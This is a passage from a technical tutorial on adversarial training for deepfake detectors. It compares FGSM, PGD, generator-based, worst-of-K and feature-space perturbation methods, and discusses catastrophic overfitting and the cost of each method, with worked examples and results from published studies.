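The first case is a linear detector with two inputs and weights *w* = (2, −1). The input is a fake, *x* = (0.6, 0.2), and fakes have the label +1. The loss is the logistic loss ln(1 + e^(−*z*)), where *z* is the detector's score before conversion to a probability. Without a perturbation, *z* = 2 × 0.6 − 0.2 = 1.0 and the loss is 0.313.

The gradient of the loss with respect to the input is −(1 − *p*)*w*, or about (−0.54, +0.27), so its signs are (−1, +1). With ε = 0.1, FGSM takes a single step to δ = (−0.1, +0.1). The input becomes (0.5, 0.3), the raw score falls to 0.7 and the loss rises to 0.403. This is the true maximum, since the other three corners of the allowed square give higher raw scores of 0.9, 1.1 and 1.3. One full-size step finds it exactly because the gradient's signs are the same throughout the square. PGD from δ = 0 with steps of 0.04 reaches the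 same corner in three steps, which takes three times as much computation.

Now let the loss curve. Suppose there is one input, δ may lie anywhere in [−1, 1], and the loss is

$$L(\delta) = 0.5 + \delta - \delta^2$$

At δ = 0 the slope is +1, so FGSM moves to δ = 1, where the loss is 0.5 + 1 − 1 = 0.5, the same as at the start. PGD from δ = 0 with a step of 0.25 moves to 0.25, where the loss is 0.6875, and then to 0.5, where the slope is zero and the loss reaches its maximum of 0.75. With a step of 0.3, PGD would alternate indefinitely between 0.3 and 0.6, with losses of 0.71 and 0.74, so it is better to keep the best point visited than the last one.

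FGSM can even make an example easier for the detector to classify. If the curved term is −1.2δ² instead of −δ², the jump to δ = 1 lowers the loss from 0.5 to 0.3. *Time-Efficient Evaluation and Enhancement of Adversarial Robustness in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) reports that in real networks, one-step perturbations meant to raise the loss lowered it on some training examples.

Deepfake detectors show signs of the same overshoot. In *Defense Against Adversarial Attacks on Audio DeepFake Detection*, Kawa, Plata and Syga (2022) attacked LCNN, a small and widely used audio detector, with FGSM at three budgets. Its equal error rate was 81% at the smallest budget and 71% at the largest, which was twice as big. Since a larger budget can't make the worst case milder, the longer step almost certainly went past the most damaging perturbations. They also ran PGD under an l2 budget, and the error rate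 rose from 95% to 98% as that budget grew.

### What PGD's answer is worth

Like any solver that stays within *S*, PGD returns only a lower bound on the true maximum loss. If it finds a loss of 0.4 on a fake, the maximum might be 0.41 or 5. To guarantee that the detector labels every version of the image correctly, the trainer would have to show that the maximum is below ln 2, which requires an upper bound. Training against PGD reduces the lower bound but doesn't necessarily reduce the maximum, so the detector may remain weak against perturbations that the search missed.

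The case for trusting PGD anyway is empirical. Mądry and colleagues ran it from 100,000 random starts on each of several images. The runs ended at perturbations about as far apart as random points in the allowed set, but their final losses were similar, with no extreme outliers. They therefore conjectured that a network robust to PGD would also resist other gradient-based attacks, though they acknowledged that isolated perturbations with higher loss could still exist.

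How well restarts work depends on the share *q* of starting points in *S* that lead uphill to the highest peak. All *R* restarts miss that peak with probability (1 − *q*)^*R*. If 1% of starting points lead to it, ten restarts miss it 90% of the time. If only one in 100,000 does, even 100,000 restarts have a 37% chance of missing it. An attacker who knows more about the detector's construction might find such a peak directly. Mądry and colleagues also worked with handwritten digits and small photographs, so their results don't establish whether a deepfake detector's loss is equally well behaved.

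### Catastrophic overfitting

FGSM needs little computation, so researchers have tried to make it sufficient for training. Wong, Rice and Kolter reported in *Fast is better than free* (2020) that FGSM from a random start could train robust networks with about as much computation as ordinary training. They also described a failure they named catastrophic overfitting, in which accuracy under PGD suddenly drops to 0%, even on the training images. Starting from δ = 0, taking too large a step, or using certain learning-rate schedules or training lengths could cause it.

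*Understanding Catastrophic Overfitting in Adversarial Training* (2021) describes catastrophic overfitting as overfitting to the weak attack rather than to the training data. In its runs, accuracy under FGSM jumped on both training and test images at about the thirteenth epoch (pass through the training data), just as accuracy under PGD collapsed on the test images.

The curved example shows why the outer minimisation can favour this. Suppose that, on the same input, detector A has the loss 0.5 + 0.1δ and detector B has the loss 0.5 + δ − δ². A's worst case is 0.6, which FGSM finds. B's worst case is 0.75, but FGSM finds only 0.5. Training against FGSM therefore favours B, even though A is better under the min-max objective. A network can lower its training loss by bending the loss surface until the single step lands where the loss is low, without becoming more robust.

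Pan (2026), in *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See*, tracked the collapse in a network trained with plain FGSM on CIFAR-10 photographs. Accuracy under ten-step PGD fell from 45% to 0.5% within one epoch, while the network continued to resist FGSM. In a rerun with finer measurements, ten-step PGD accuracy fell from 44% to 11% within 100 batches, while clean accuracy rose from 73% to 80%. The FGSM and PGD directions went from closely aligned (a cosine of 0.82) to unrelated (0.00). Accuracy under three-step PGD meanwhile rose to 86%, so a trainer who checked progress with only three steps would have concluded that training was going very well.

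Pan attributes the collapse to a drift in the weights. Moving in a straight line from a running average of the weights to the collapsed weights changed the training loss by no more than 7.5% but destroyed about 70% to 77% of the robustness. Because the drift barely changes the training loss, training does not reverse it. *Unveiling the Backdoor Mechanism Hidden Behind Catastrophic Overfitting in Fast Adversarial Training* (2026) instead proposes that the one-step perturbation works like a backdoor trigger, a pattern that a network has learned to respond to in a fixed way. If so, a deepfake detector trained with perturbations only on fakes would be especially vulnerable, because the pattern would reveal the label.

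There are many remedies for the collapse, and each has a drawback. *Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training* (2020) adds a penalty, GradAlign, that keeps the gradients at neighbouring points aligned. It prevented the collapse but made training about three times slower than plain FGSM. *Towards Understanding Fast Adversarial Training* (2020) found that random starts still failed occasionally, and that switching to PGD for a few batches helped the network recover. *SORA* lists other families of methods, including some that adapt the step size to each input and some that start from perturbations saved earlier in training.

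In *FastAT Benchmark*, Pan and Yao (2026) trained models with more than twenty of these methods under the same conditions. The table gives robust accuracy under AutoAttack, a standard set of four strong attacks, on two photo datasets, one with 10 classes and one with 100. NuAT and LIET are one-step methods. NuAT penalises differences between the model's outputs for clean and perturbed inputs, and LIET removes label information from the perturbation.

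| Training method | Robust, CIFAR-10 | Robust, CIFAR-100 | Time, CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM from zero | 37.3% | 16.6% | 33 min |
| FGSM, random start | 43.1% | 21.4% | 32 min |
| GradAlign | 48.0% | 25.4% | 94 min |
| NuAT | 50.1% | 14.4% | 49 min |
| LIET | 50.0% | 26.6% | 43 min |
| PGD | 44.3% | 21.4% | 116 min |
| PGD, averaged weights | 50.5% | 26.9% | 117 min |

The one-step methods also use averaged weights, so the fair comparison is with the last row. LIET comes within half a point of it in well under half the time. NuAT does equally well on ten classes but fails badly on a hundred. Plain FGSM avoids a score near zero, probably because the benchmark keeps the version of each network that did best against PGD on held-out images, which excludes versions from after the collapse. Another one-step method, ELLE, averaged 32% on CIFAR-10 with a standard deviation of 25 points over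 three runs, so one good run is weak evidence that such a method is reliable.

Pan's remedy is to reset the weights to their running average whenever held-out accuracy under PGD drops more than 8 points below its best. On CIFAR-10, two of four runs collapsed without the reset and none of four collapsed with it. The runs with the reset averaged 50.45% under AutoAttack. Pan calculates that four runs without a collapse are still compatible with a true collapse rate as high as 53%. The timing of the reset also matters. In one run, a threshold of 10 points delayed the reset by one epoch, and the final accuracy was 7.9% instead of 50.6%. The reset doesn't rescue plain FGSM training, because the running average eventually drifts too.

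One-step training is workable in 2026, but it needs monitoring. The evidence comes from photographs of everyday objects and may not carry over to a detector that depends on faint traces. Anyone training a deepfake detector this way should test it on held-out data with at least ten PGD steps after every epoch, and keep earlier weights in case it collapses.

### Generators trained to attack

Instead of searching afresh for every input, a trainer can let a second network *G*, with weights φ, produce the perturbation, as Wang and colleagues did for blur. The maximum then runs over φ. As long as the outputs of *G* stay within *S*,

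$$\max_{\varphi}\; \mathbb{E}\big[L(f_\theta(x+G_\varphi(x)),\,y)\big] \;\le\; \mathbb{E}\Big[\max_{\delta\in S} L(f_\theta(x+\delta),\,y)\Big]$$

because one set of weights has to serve every input. A generator is fast once trained, but it tends to be weaker than a separate search for each image, and it has to keep up with the detector.

SLADD, the method in *Self-supervised Learning of Adversarial Example* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2022), uses a generator to choose how to forge a face. It takes a real image and a fake one, and the generator picks one of ten facial regions, one of four blending options (three techniques and "do nothing") and, for one of the techniques, a blending ratio between 0 and 1. SLADD then pastes that region of the fake onto the real face. Unlike a small perturbation, this changes the correct label from real to fake.

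The objective is a minimum over the detector's weights and a maximum over the generator's weights, and the two networks take turns to update. Picking a region is a discrete choice, so no gradient can flow back through it. Chen and colleagues get round this with REINFORCE, a method from reinforcement learning. The generator outputs a probability for each option, the software samples one, and the update moves φ along

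$$\bar{L}\;\nabla_\varphi \log p_\varphi(\text{choice})$$

where $\bar L$ is the detector's average loss on the batch. Choices that coincide with a high loss become more probable. As written, every choice in a batch gets credit for the same average, so the generator needs many batches to tell a hard forgery from an easy one.

They trained on one forgery method at a time and tested on three other collections. The average AUC over all twelve combinations was 0.769 with the trained generator and 0.716 with forgeries chosen at random from the same options, so the search clearly helped. When they replaced the forgeries with general image edits such as rotation, a trained generator reached 0.711 and random choice 0.710, so searching an unsuitable set gained almost nothing. The detector also had to identify the region, the blending type and the ratio, and the generator's loss included those tasks,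 so the generator learned to produce forgeries that were hard to describe as well as hard to detect. None of these tests used perturbations computed against the finished detector.

*SHIELD* (Uddin, Khan and colleagues, 2025) also describes min-max training, but its maximisation targets models other than the detector it defends. It trains a generator to disguise fake speech, using a loss with three parts. One keeps the sound close to the original, and the other two reward the generator for fooling a discriminator trained alongside it and a group of detectors trained beforehand. The defended detector is a separate model that learns from the generator's finished output. A second generator processes each recording, and the detector learns by comparing the recording before and after that processing. The disguised recordings are therefore transfer attacks on the final detector, and training on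 them doesn't solve its inner problem.

The disguises vary widely in how well they work. One generator reduced the RawNet3 detector's accuracy on a standard speech collection from 99.9% to 0.3%, whereas another left it at 99.2%. SHIELD scored between 96.7% and 99.8% in every test on disguised recordings, including those where its processing generator had a different design from the attacking one. Nobody in those tests had trained a generator against SHIELD, so the scores measure its resistance to attackers who don't know about it.

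### Choosing among candidates

For edits such as recompression, it can be enough to try a few and keep the worst. Fatima, Khan and Behzad (2025), in *Attack-Aware Deepfake Detection under Counter-Forensic Manipulations*, do this with six families of edits: JPEG recompression, slight warping, denoising followed by fresh artificial grain, smoothing of seams, small colour shifts, and the re-encoding that social apps apply. For each training image, the software samples *K* = 3 edits, scores all three results and trains on the one with the highest loss:

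$$t^* = \arg\max_{t\in\{t_1,t_2,t_3\}} L\big(f_\theta(t(x)),\,y\big)$$

Selecting the worst of three random candidates needs only forward passes, so it works with edits that have no usable gradient. The highest loss it finds is the exact maximum for those three and a lower bound on the maximum for the whole list. If one of the six families is the worst for a given image, a random three include it half the time.

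The finished detector ranked every fake above every real image, both on clean images and after each of the six edits. Its worst result at the chosen threshold was 2 errors in 240 images, with artificial grain added. The test was too easy to reveal much, and it used the same families of edits that the detector had trained on. Fatima and colleagues give no figures for a detector trained on one random edit per image, so we can't tell whether picking the worst of three helped.

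Choosing the worst of several candidates works when the list is short, but high-dimensional perturbations such as pixel noise require gradients. On the opening section's linear detector, which has 150,528 inputs, the most damaging of a thousand random draws would lower the raw score by about 0.04, while the worst possible perturbation would lower it by 4.72.

Kawa and colleagues choose among attacks instead. They fine-tuned LCNN with three attacks and a fourth option of leaving the recordings unperturbed. The attacks were FGSM, PGD under an l2 budget, and FAB, which looks for the smallest change that reverses the label. A vector of four probabilities decides which option comes next. After option *i* has produced a loss, the software updates the vector as follows:

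1. Cap the loss at 1 and blend it into the option's weight: $w_i \leftarrow \tfrac{1}{5}\min(L_i, 1) + \tfrac{4}{5}w_i$.
2. Divide all four weights by their sum.
3. Average each weight with a fixed share, which is 1/3 for "no attack" and 2/9 for each attack.

If the probabilities start at those fixed shares and PGD produces a loss of 1.5, the cap reduces the loss to 1, and PGD's probability rises from 22% to 27%. The averaging keeps every attack at 11% or more and "no attack" at 17% or more, so no single option can take nearly all of the probability.

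The average equal error rate under white-box attack fell from 78.7% to 12.5%, while the rate on unperturbed recordings rose from 2.3% to 8.8%. With the cap but without the blending in line 1 or the fixed shares in line 3, the switching rule did worse than random selection. Adding the blending made it slightly better than random, and only the fixed shares produced a clear improvement. Much of the improvement may come from the guaranteed supply of unperturbed recordings.

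The rule also uses past losses to estimate which attack will raise the loss most and runs only that one, so it doesn't compute a maximum. Running all three attacks on each recording and training on the highest loss would be closer to the min-max objective, but would take correspondingly more computation.

### Why stored examples go stale

The cheapest approach, training on stored examples, replaces the min-max objective with

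$$\min_\theta\; \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} L\big(f_\theta(x_i+\delta_i),\,y_i\big), \qquad \delta_i \text{ fixed}$$

The max has gone. What remains is ordinary training on a different collection of images.

For the two-input detector with *w* = (2, −1), the stored perturbation is (−0.1, +0.1), which gives a loss of 0.403. Suppose training changes the weights to (1, 2). The unperturbed fake still has a raw score of 0.6 + 0.4 = 1.0 and a loss of 0.313. The stored example now scores 1.1, with a loss of 0.287, so it has become easier to detect than the unperturbed fake. But the worst perturbation for the new weights is (−0.1, −0.1), which lowers the raw score to 0.7 and raises the loss to 0.403, the same as before. Training appears to have removed the weakness if we test only the stored example, but the detector is now vulnerable to a different perturbation.

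Perturbations computed on a different detector may be far from the worst case. When Kawa and colleagues computed FAB perturbations on LCNN itself, LCNN's equal error rate rose to 63%, but FAB perturbations computed on RawNet3 left it at 2.3%, the same as with no attack. Transferred PGD perturbations raised the error rate more than transferred FAB did, but the strongest from either of the other two detectors raised it to only 29%, compared with 98% for PGD computed on LCNN. Tests of trained detectors show that training on transferred examples can still help against the attack that produced them.

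Old perturbations are still useful as starting points. FGSM-PGI, one of the methods in Pan and Yao's benchmark, starts each one-step search from information saved earlier in training, then takes a fresh gradient at the current weights. It reached 49.9% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10. However, the saved information takes up memory, and on larger images the method needed 18.6 gigabytes, compared with 4.6 for plain FGSM. Another compromise is to regenerate stored examples every few epochs, but this works less well as the time since the last refresh grows.

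### Cost and choice of solver

A pass is one forward and one backward run through the detector. Ordinary training takes one pass per update. Training with *K*-step PGD takes *K* + 1, with *K* passes to find the perturbation and one to update the weights. Including the loss on the clean input adds another pass.

| Solver | Strength | Cost per update | Gradients needed | Typical failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
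| FGSM | Exact for a linear detector, unreliable on a curved loss | 2 passes | Yes | Overshooting, catastrophic overfitting |
| PGD, *K* steps | High | *K* + 1 passes | Yes | Steps too few or too short, vanishing gradient |
| PGD, *R* restarts | Highest of these for pixel noise | About *RK* + 1 passes | Yes | Misses narrow peaks, too slow for most training |
| Generator trained against the detector | Varies with its training | About 2 passes, plus the generator's own training | Yes, or REINFORCE | Falls behind the detector, repeats a few tricks |
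| Worst of *K* candidates | Exact for the candidates tried | *K* forward runs + 1 pass | No | Misses everything not on the list |
| Switching among attacks | That of the attack drawn | Cost of that attack + 1 pass | For most attacks | Draws an easy attack when another would do more damage |
| Stored examples | Falls as the detector changes | 1 pass, after a one-off cost | Only when making them | Detector learns the saved images |

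Training time increases less than the number of passes suggests. Sun and colleagues trained a ResNet-50, a standard 50-layer image network, in about 3.3 hours without adversarial training and 15 hours with it, about 4.5 times as long. They appear to have used ten PGD steps, which would mean at least eleven passes. Loading and decoding the images takes the same time either way, and the attack passes can skip the weight gradients, which account for roughly a third of a full pass. In Pan and Yao's benchmark, PGD training took about 3.5 times as long as FGSM training.

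For most deepfake detectors, a four- or fivefold increase in training time is acceptable, since a 15-hour run on one graphics processor is manageable. It makes sense to start with PGD and switch to a one-step method only if the dataset is too large. If attackers are expected to use both computed noise and everyday edits, the software can run PGD and a worst-of-*K* search on the same input and train on whichever result has the higher loss.

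## Perturbing the detector's internal features

PGD on pixels backpropagates through the whole network at every step. A trainer can avoid much of that computation by perturbing the features computed partway through the network instead of the image. The resulting detector tolerates changes to those features. An attacker can only change the input, so how much this tolerance helps depends on how far a change in the input can move the features.

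### The inner problem at a hidden layer

*Suppressing Forgery-Specific Shortcuts for Generalizable Deepfake Detection* (2026) describes a common deepfake detector design that applies two functions in sequence. An encoder *e* turns the input *x* into a list of numbers called features, *h* = *e*(*x*), and a head *g* turns the features into a score. The encoder may be a large network such as CLIP, pre-trained to match images with captions, and the head can be as small as a single layer. A trainer can also split the network at an earlier layer and treat everything after the split as the head.

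The inner maximisation now runs over a perturbation η of the features:

$$\max_{\|\eta\|\le r}\; L\big(g(e(x)+\eta),\,y\big)$$

The budget *r* is in the units of the features, and the norm is l2 unless stated otherwise. One update goes as follows.

1. Run the encoder once and keep *h*.
2. Score *h* + η with the head, compute the loss, and backpropagate as far as *h*. The gradient stops there.
3. Move η a small step in the direction that raises the loss, and shrink it to length *r* if it has grown longer.
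4. Repeat lines 2 and 3 as often as needed.
5. Hold η fixed and update all the weights to lower the loss at *h* + η. This time the gradient continues back through the encoder.

Only line 5 requires backpropagation through the encoder. If the head accounts for a share *s* of the computation, *n* search steps and the update take about 1 + *ns* passes, compared with *n* + 1 for PGD on the input. With ten steps and a head that accounts for 1% of the computation, that is 1.1 passes instead of 11. If the head accounts for half the computation, it is 6. A trainer who freezes the encoder's weights and does not augment the inputs can compute each *h* once and reuse it.

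### A linear head in closed form

Give fakes the label *y* = +1 and real inputs *y* = −1, and let the head compute *z* = *w*·*h* + *b*, where a positive *z* means "fake". The margin *m* = *yz* is positive when the detector is right, and the logistic loss ln(1 + e^(−*m*)) falls as the margin rises, so the worst η is the one that lowers the margin most. Adding η changes the margin by *y w*·η. The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality limits how negative this can be:

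$$y\,w\cdot\eta \;\ge\; -\|w\|\,\|\eta\| \;\ge\; -r\|w\|$$

Both inequalities become equalities when η has length *r* and points directly against *yw*. Therefore

$$\eta^* = -\,y\,r\,\frac{w}{\|w\|}, \qquad \max_{\|\eta\|\le r} L = \ln\!\big(1+e^{\,r\|w\|-m}\big)$$

and the margin falls by exactly *r*‖*w*‖. Take *w* = (3, 4), which has length 5, with *b* = −1 and a fake whose features are (1, 0.5). Its margin is 3 + 2 − 1 = 4 and its loss 0.018. With *r* = 0.5 the worst perturbation is (−0.3, −0.4). The features become (0.7, 0.1), the margin drops by 2.5 to 1.5, and the loss rises to 0.20.

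Finding η* for a linear head therefore requires no search, but the formula also shows that this training imposes only a weak requirement. η* is the same for every fake and reversed for every real input, whereas PGD on pixels can find a different weakness in each picture. Since *m*/‖*w*‖ is the distance from the features to the decision boundary, the training only requires each example to lie more than *r* from the boundary on the correct side.

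The encoder doesn't learn much from it either. The gradient that reaches *h* is −*yw* times a factor between 0 and 1, which depends on the margin. In the example, the perturbation raises that factor from 0.018 to 0.18, so the update is ten times larger but has the same direction as in ordinary training. The update doesn't specifically train the encoder to react less to small changes in the pixels.

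When the head has several layers, the loss is curved and the worst η differs from one input to the next. Training then needs PGD again, which may again fail to reach the maximum.

### How an encoder can escape a fixed budget

If the encoder in the example multiplies all its features by 100 and the head divides *w* by 100, every score stays the same. But ‖*w*‖ is now 0.05, so a perturbation of length 0.5 lowers the margin by only 0.025, and the worst-case loss falls from 0.20 to 0.019. Pixel edits are still just as effective, because the same edit now moves the features 100 times as far. Training against a fixed *r* therefore encourages this rescaling, which can't be detected from the training loss.

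Language researchers ran into the problem early because words are discrete, so they usually perturb a word's embedding, the list of numbers that represents it. *Adversarial Training Methods for Semi-Supervised Text Classification* (2016) points out that a model could make bounded perturbations insignificant by learning embeddings with a very large norm, and normalises the embeddings to prevent this. *Robust Multilingual Part-of-Speech Tagging via Adversarial Training* (2017) gives every entry mean 0 and variance 1 and also adapts the perturbation budget to the number of entries. A list of *d* such entries has a typical norm of √*d*, so a fixed budget would allow a smaller relative change as *d* grows. *Word Embedding Perturbation for Sentence Classification* (2018) instead multiplies each entry by a factor close to 1, so the size of the perturbation depends on the size of the entry.

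All of these also apply to a deepfake detector. The simplest is probably to divide *h* by its own length before adding η. A budget of *r* = 0.1 then turns the feature vector by at most about 6 degrees, whatever the encoder does. Alternatively, the trainer can set *r* to a fixed fraction of the average feature length in each batch. Many normalisation layers end with a learned multiplier, which would reopen the loophole, so η should be added after the normalisation but before any trainable scaling. Freezing the encoder also closes the loophole, provided η is added directly to the encoder's output.

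### What a ball of features covers

An encoder has Lipschitz constant *K* if any input change δ moves the features by at most *K*‖δ‖. (*K* was the number of PGD steps earlier; in this section it is always the Lipschitz constant.) An input attack with an l2 budget of ε therefore moves the features by at most *K*ε. If *K*ε ≤ *r* and the head is correct everywhere within *r* of *h*, the detector is correct for every perturbation within that budget. If *K*ε > *r*, the feature training no longer guarantees this, though the detector may still withstand the attack, because *K* describes the encoder's most sensitive point and most inputs are less sensitive.

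The ball of radius *r* can also be the wrong shape. For example, an encoder might have two features, 10 times the first input value and 0.1 times the second. With ε = 0.1, the attacker can change the first feature by up to 1 and the second by up to 0.01, so the reachable changes form a long, thin ellipse. A ball with *r* = 0.5 misses both ends of the ellipse, and about 98% of the ball lies outside it. Training on the ball reduces accuracy to defend against points the attacker can't reach, and still leaves the detector vulnerable to larger changes in the first feature.

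Feature-space points that no input can reach are easy to find in real networks. The final features of a ResNet-50 are averages of ReLU outputs, so no image produces a negative one, but η* can push a small feature below zero. For text, *Interpretable Adversarial Training for Text* (2019) notes that a perturbed embedding typically no longer corresponds to any word.

Malware detection has the same difficulty in a stricter form. *A Framework for Enhancing Deep Neural Networks Against Adversarial Malware* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2020) applied min-max training to feature vectors that record properties such as which system functions a program calls. These features are the classifier's input, not a hidden layer, but an attacker still has to turn the perturbed vector back into a working malicious program. The inner search can stay within the permitted edits if the defender knows them. Otherwise, Li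 and colleagues use small perturbations that may match no working program, an approach they report had limited success against attacks. Their framework averaged 98.5% accuracy on one dataset when attacker and defender each knew something about the other, and 76.0% on adversarial examples from a competition in which neither did. The datasets differ, so the gap is only suggestive.

In deepfake detectors, small input changes probably move the features a long way, which is the more worrying mismatch. *On the Separation of Human and AI-Generated Images in CLIP Embedding Space* (2026) describes gradient searches that moved AI-generated images substantially within CLIP's feature space while barely changing how they looked. *Active Adversarial Noise Suppression for Image Forgery Localization* (2025) found that, in networks that mark the forged part of a picture, adversarial noise shifted the relevant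 features far more than the pixels.

The guarantee is very hard to reach at the usual pixel budget of 8/255, where a perturbation can have an l2 length of about 12. Features of length 1 are at most 2 apart, and the two classes need a gap of 2*r*, so *r* can be at most 1. Covering the pixel attack would then require *K* to be at most about 0.08.

Moving the search inside the network doesn't avoid the problem of the vanishing trace either. Take a real image *c* and the matching fake *c* + *t*. Their features are at most *K*‖*t*‖ apart, and the balls of radius *r* around them must not overlap, so 2*r* ≤ *K*‖*t*‖. Together with *K*ε ≤ *r*, this gives ε ≤ ‖*t*‖/2, the same limit as in pixel space. Training with a modest *r* may well work where training with PGD on pixels does not, but only because it doesn't cover the same attacks.

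### Training on the input and a hidden layer together

*Harnessing the Vulnerability of Latent Layers in Adversarially Trained Models* (Kumari, Singh and colleagues, 2019) introduces latent adversarial training, which deals with the mismatch by keeping the input search and adding a second search at a hidden layer. Kumari and colleagues began with networks already trained against PGD on the input, then attacked the hidden layers directly. The part of the network after the attacked layer was usually much less robust than the whole network. That alone doesn't prove the whole network is weak, since allowed changes to the input may not be able to produce some of the damaging feature changes. They also observe that the Lipschitz constant of the whole network is at most the product of the constants of its two parts. Making the parts less sensitive can therefore help the whole network, though the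 whole can be insensitive even when its parts are not.

A PGD attack on an input changes the features at the chosen layer. The feature budget *r* is set in proportion to the largest change in any single feature, averaged over attacks. This keeps the budget on the scale of real attacks. It also makes the budget grow if the features grow, so the detector can't make the perturbations negligible by enlarging its features. A budget based on the average can be too small for attacks that move the features more than usual, so a high percentile would be safer.

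Each update of their fine-tuning runs PGD on the input, then a separate PGD search at the hidden layer starting from the clean features. The loss is a weighted sum,

$$\omega\,L\big(f_\theta(x+\delta),y\big) + (1-\omega)\,L\big(g(h+\eta),y\big)$$

and ω = 0.2 worked best on CIFAR-10, so the hidden-layer term had most of the weight. The table compares this with further training on input PGD alone and with random noise at the hidden layer. Robust accuracy is under 100-step PGD on the input. SVHN is a set of photographed house numbers, and Restricted ImageNet groups a subset of a large photo collection into nine classes.

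| Dataset | Robust, input PGD alone | Robust, random feature noise | Robust, worst-case features | Clean, input PGD alone | Clean, worst-case features |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 46.2% | 46.4% | 53.0% | 87.3% | 87.8% |
| CIFAR-100 | 22.2% | 21.9% | 26.4% | 60.4% | 60.9% |
| SVHN | 53.5% | 54.0% | 60.0% | 91.9% | 91.7% |
| Restricted ImageNet | 16.0% | 17.3% | 20.1% | 91.8% | 89.9% |
| MNIST | 92.9% | 92.2% | 93.3% | 98.4% | 98.4% |

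Random noise had almost no effect in most of these tests, so the maximisation matters, as does how well it is done. Training with a single FGSM step at the hidden layer gave 48.8% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10, compared with 53.8% for PGD under the same ten-step test. Robustness improved as Kumari and colleagues perturbed deeper layers, then declined over the last few. They attribute the decline to those layers being more robust to begin with. Another explanation may be that the part of the network after the perturbation is so simple there that resisting it takes little more than a wider margin, as in the linear case.

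This direct comparison with input PGD is favourable, but it supports adding a feature search to PGD rather than replacing PGD. The fine-tuning lasted only one to five epochs, and each update required extra computation. The networks also did better against transferred perturbations and two query attacks that don't use gradients, so the gain is less likely to come merely from gradients that have become hard to follow. However, all of the images were digits or ordinary photographs.

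Kumari and colleagues also reverse the process to create an attack. The attack first finds a damaging η, then searches for an allowed input change that brings the features as close as possible to *h* + η. On MNIST it cut accuracy to 90.8%, compared with 92.5% for 100-step PGD. On the two CIFAR sets it was about as strong as PGD. A trainer could use the same search to check how much of a feature ball an input attack can reach.

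### Where deepfake studies put the perturbation

The audio method of Cui and colleagues, described earlier for its choice of frequency band, sounds from its description like a feature-space method, since it aims at "sensitive feature subspaces". It does contain a true inner maximisation: five PGD steps of 0.002, with a budget of 0.01, raise the detection loss before each update. But the search changes the mel-spectrogram, which is the input to their network, the speech recogniser Whisper. No hidden layer is perturbed adversarially. (A later module does add random noise inside the network, to vary which of several compressed versions of the features it uses, but nothing searches for the noise that does most harm.)

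Their setup would have suited a feature search. They keep Whisper's encoder frozen and train only the layers after it, so the encoder can't rescale its features. Each PGD step still runs forward and backward through the encoder, which a search starting from the encoder's output would have avoided. They estimate that on the larger of their two networks, five steps increased training time by about 115% and ten steps by 220%. Their search, however, only covers features that some spectrogram can produce. Because the encoder is frozen, training can't make it more stable with either search, so the later layers have to learn to disregard whatever the perturbation does to its output.

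No image or video detector published in 2025 or 2026 seems to train against the worst change to its own hidden features, though several come close. In *Exposing and Mitigating Temporal Attack in Deepfake Video Detection*, Gu, Shao and colleagues (2026) train a generator to raise the loss and shift the detector's features, but only by altering the video's temporal spectrum. *Provenance Detection for AI-Generated Images* (2025) likewise perturbs pixels and uses features only to measure the damage.

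Other papers change the features without looking for the worst change. *CO-SPY* (2025) mixes the features of real and fake images and gives the mixtures in-between labels, while *Unmasking Deepfakes* (2025) blanks out parts of the hidden features of speech. *How Noise Benefits AI-generated Image Detection* (2025) trains a small network to choose noise that helps classification. *Patch-Discontinuity Mining for Generalized Deepfake Detection* (2025) moves features along directions that leave the class unchanged. This is almost the opposite of η*, which for a linear head points straight towards the other class. In *Maximum Entropy Adversarial Learning for Generalizable Forgery Detection* (2026), "adversarial" refers to confusing a second network that tries to tell forgery types apart, not to searching for the worst change.

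### Resisting an attacker and recognising new forgeries

As with the blur experiments, better recognition of unfamiliar forgeries (generalisation) is only weak evidence that a detector resists an attacker. The two aims can even conflict. *SimLBR* (2026), an image detector built for generalisation, blends a small amount of a fake image's features into a real image's and labels the result fake. The detector therefore learns a tight boundary around real images and treats anything slightly unusual as fake. Feature-space min-max training with the same *r* for both classes trains a detector to classify every point near a real image as real, including some of those blends. Perturbing only the fakes mostly removes the conflict.

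Most of Cui and colleagues' evidence concerns generalisation. Their comparison of frequency bands, for example, used unaltered fakes from unfamiliar tools. On the larger network, the error rate on such fakes was 0.95% with no PGD steps, 1.02% with one, 0.87% with five and 0.86% with ten. Differences this small could easily be noise. They also ran a test they call an "attack", which used background noise and changes of speed and volume, none of them computed to fool the detector. The error rate in that test fell from 3.57% to 2.44%.

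They ran computed attacks only on the full system and an untreated baseline. Under PGD with a budget of 0.002, the error rate was 3.81% for the full system and 11.42% for the baseline. Under the Carlini–Wagner l2 attack, the rates were 5.24% and 15.85%. The full system is clearly harder to fool at these budgets, though the PGD budget is a fifth of the one used in training. It is unclear how much of this robustness comes from the adversarial training. The feature-compression module alone also lowered the error on unfamiliar fakes to 0.91%, exactly as much as the perturbations did, and the two parts were not attacked separately.

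*Breaking Latent Prior Bias in Detectors for Generalizable AIGC Image Detection* provides the most direct comparison with pixel PGD for images. The "latent" it perturbs is the generator's starting noise, not a layer of the detector. Both its 6,000 adversarial images and the pixel-perturbed images it compares them with are stored examples. Each detector was CLIP with a small set of added trainable weights. Average accuracy over eight image generators, only one of them used in training, was 94.6% with the starting-noise examples, between 81.8% and 83.5% with nine versions of FGSM and PGD examples, and 79.2% with neither.

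That is a large advantage in generalisation, although a ResNet-50 trained the same way fell from 99.3% to 84.1% on images from the generator it had been trained on. The study tested resistance to attack only by repeating its own search over starting noise, which fooled the untreated detector in 75% of trials and the best retrained one in 25%. It doesn't report a pixel-level attack on the finished detector.

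No comparable experiment seems to exist for hidden features in a deepfake detector. It would require training only four copies of the same detector: one ordinarily, one with PGD on the input, one with PGD on normalised features, and one with random feature noise of the same length. One would then test each copy against PGD on the input and on unaltered fakes from new generators. If the feature-trained copy beat the noise-trained one only on the new fakes, the method would be a useful regulariser, but a detector exposed to attackers would still need training with PGD on the input.

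## Updating the detector on the perturbed examples

The inner step produces one perturbation for each example in the batch, whether it searches over pixels, frequencies or hidden features. The outer step then adjusts the weights so that the detector does better on the perturbed examples. In code this looks like ordinary training on altered inputs, and a theorem from 1967 explains why treating it that way is nearly correct.

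### Danskin's theorem

Write φ(θ) for the worst-case loss on one input:

$$\varphi(\theta) = \max_{\delta\in S} L\big(f_\theta(x+\delta),\,y\big)$$

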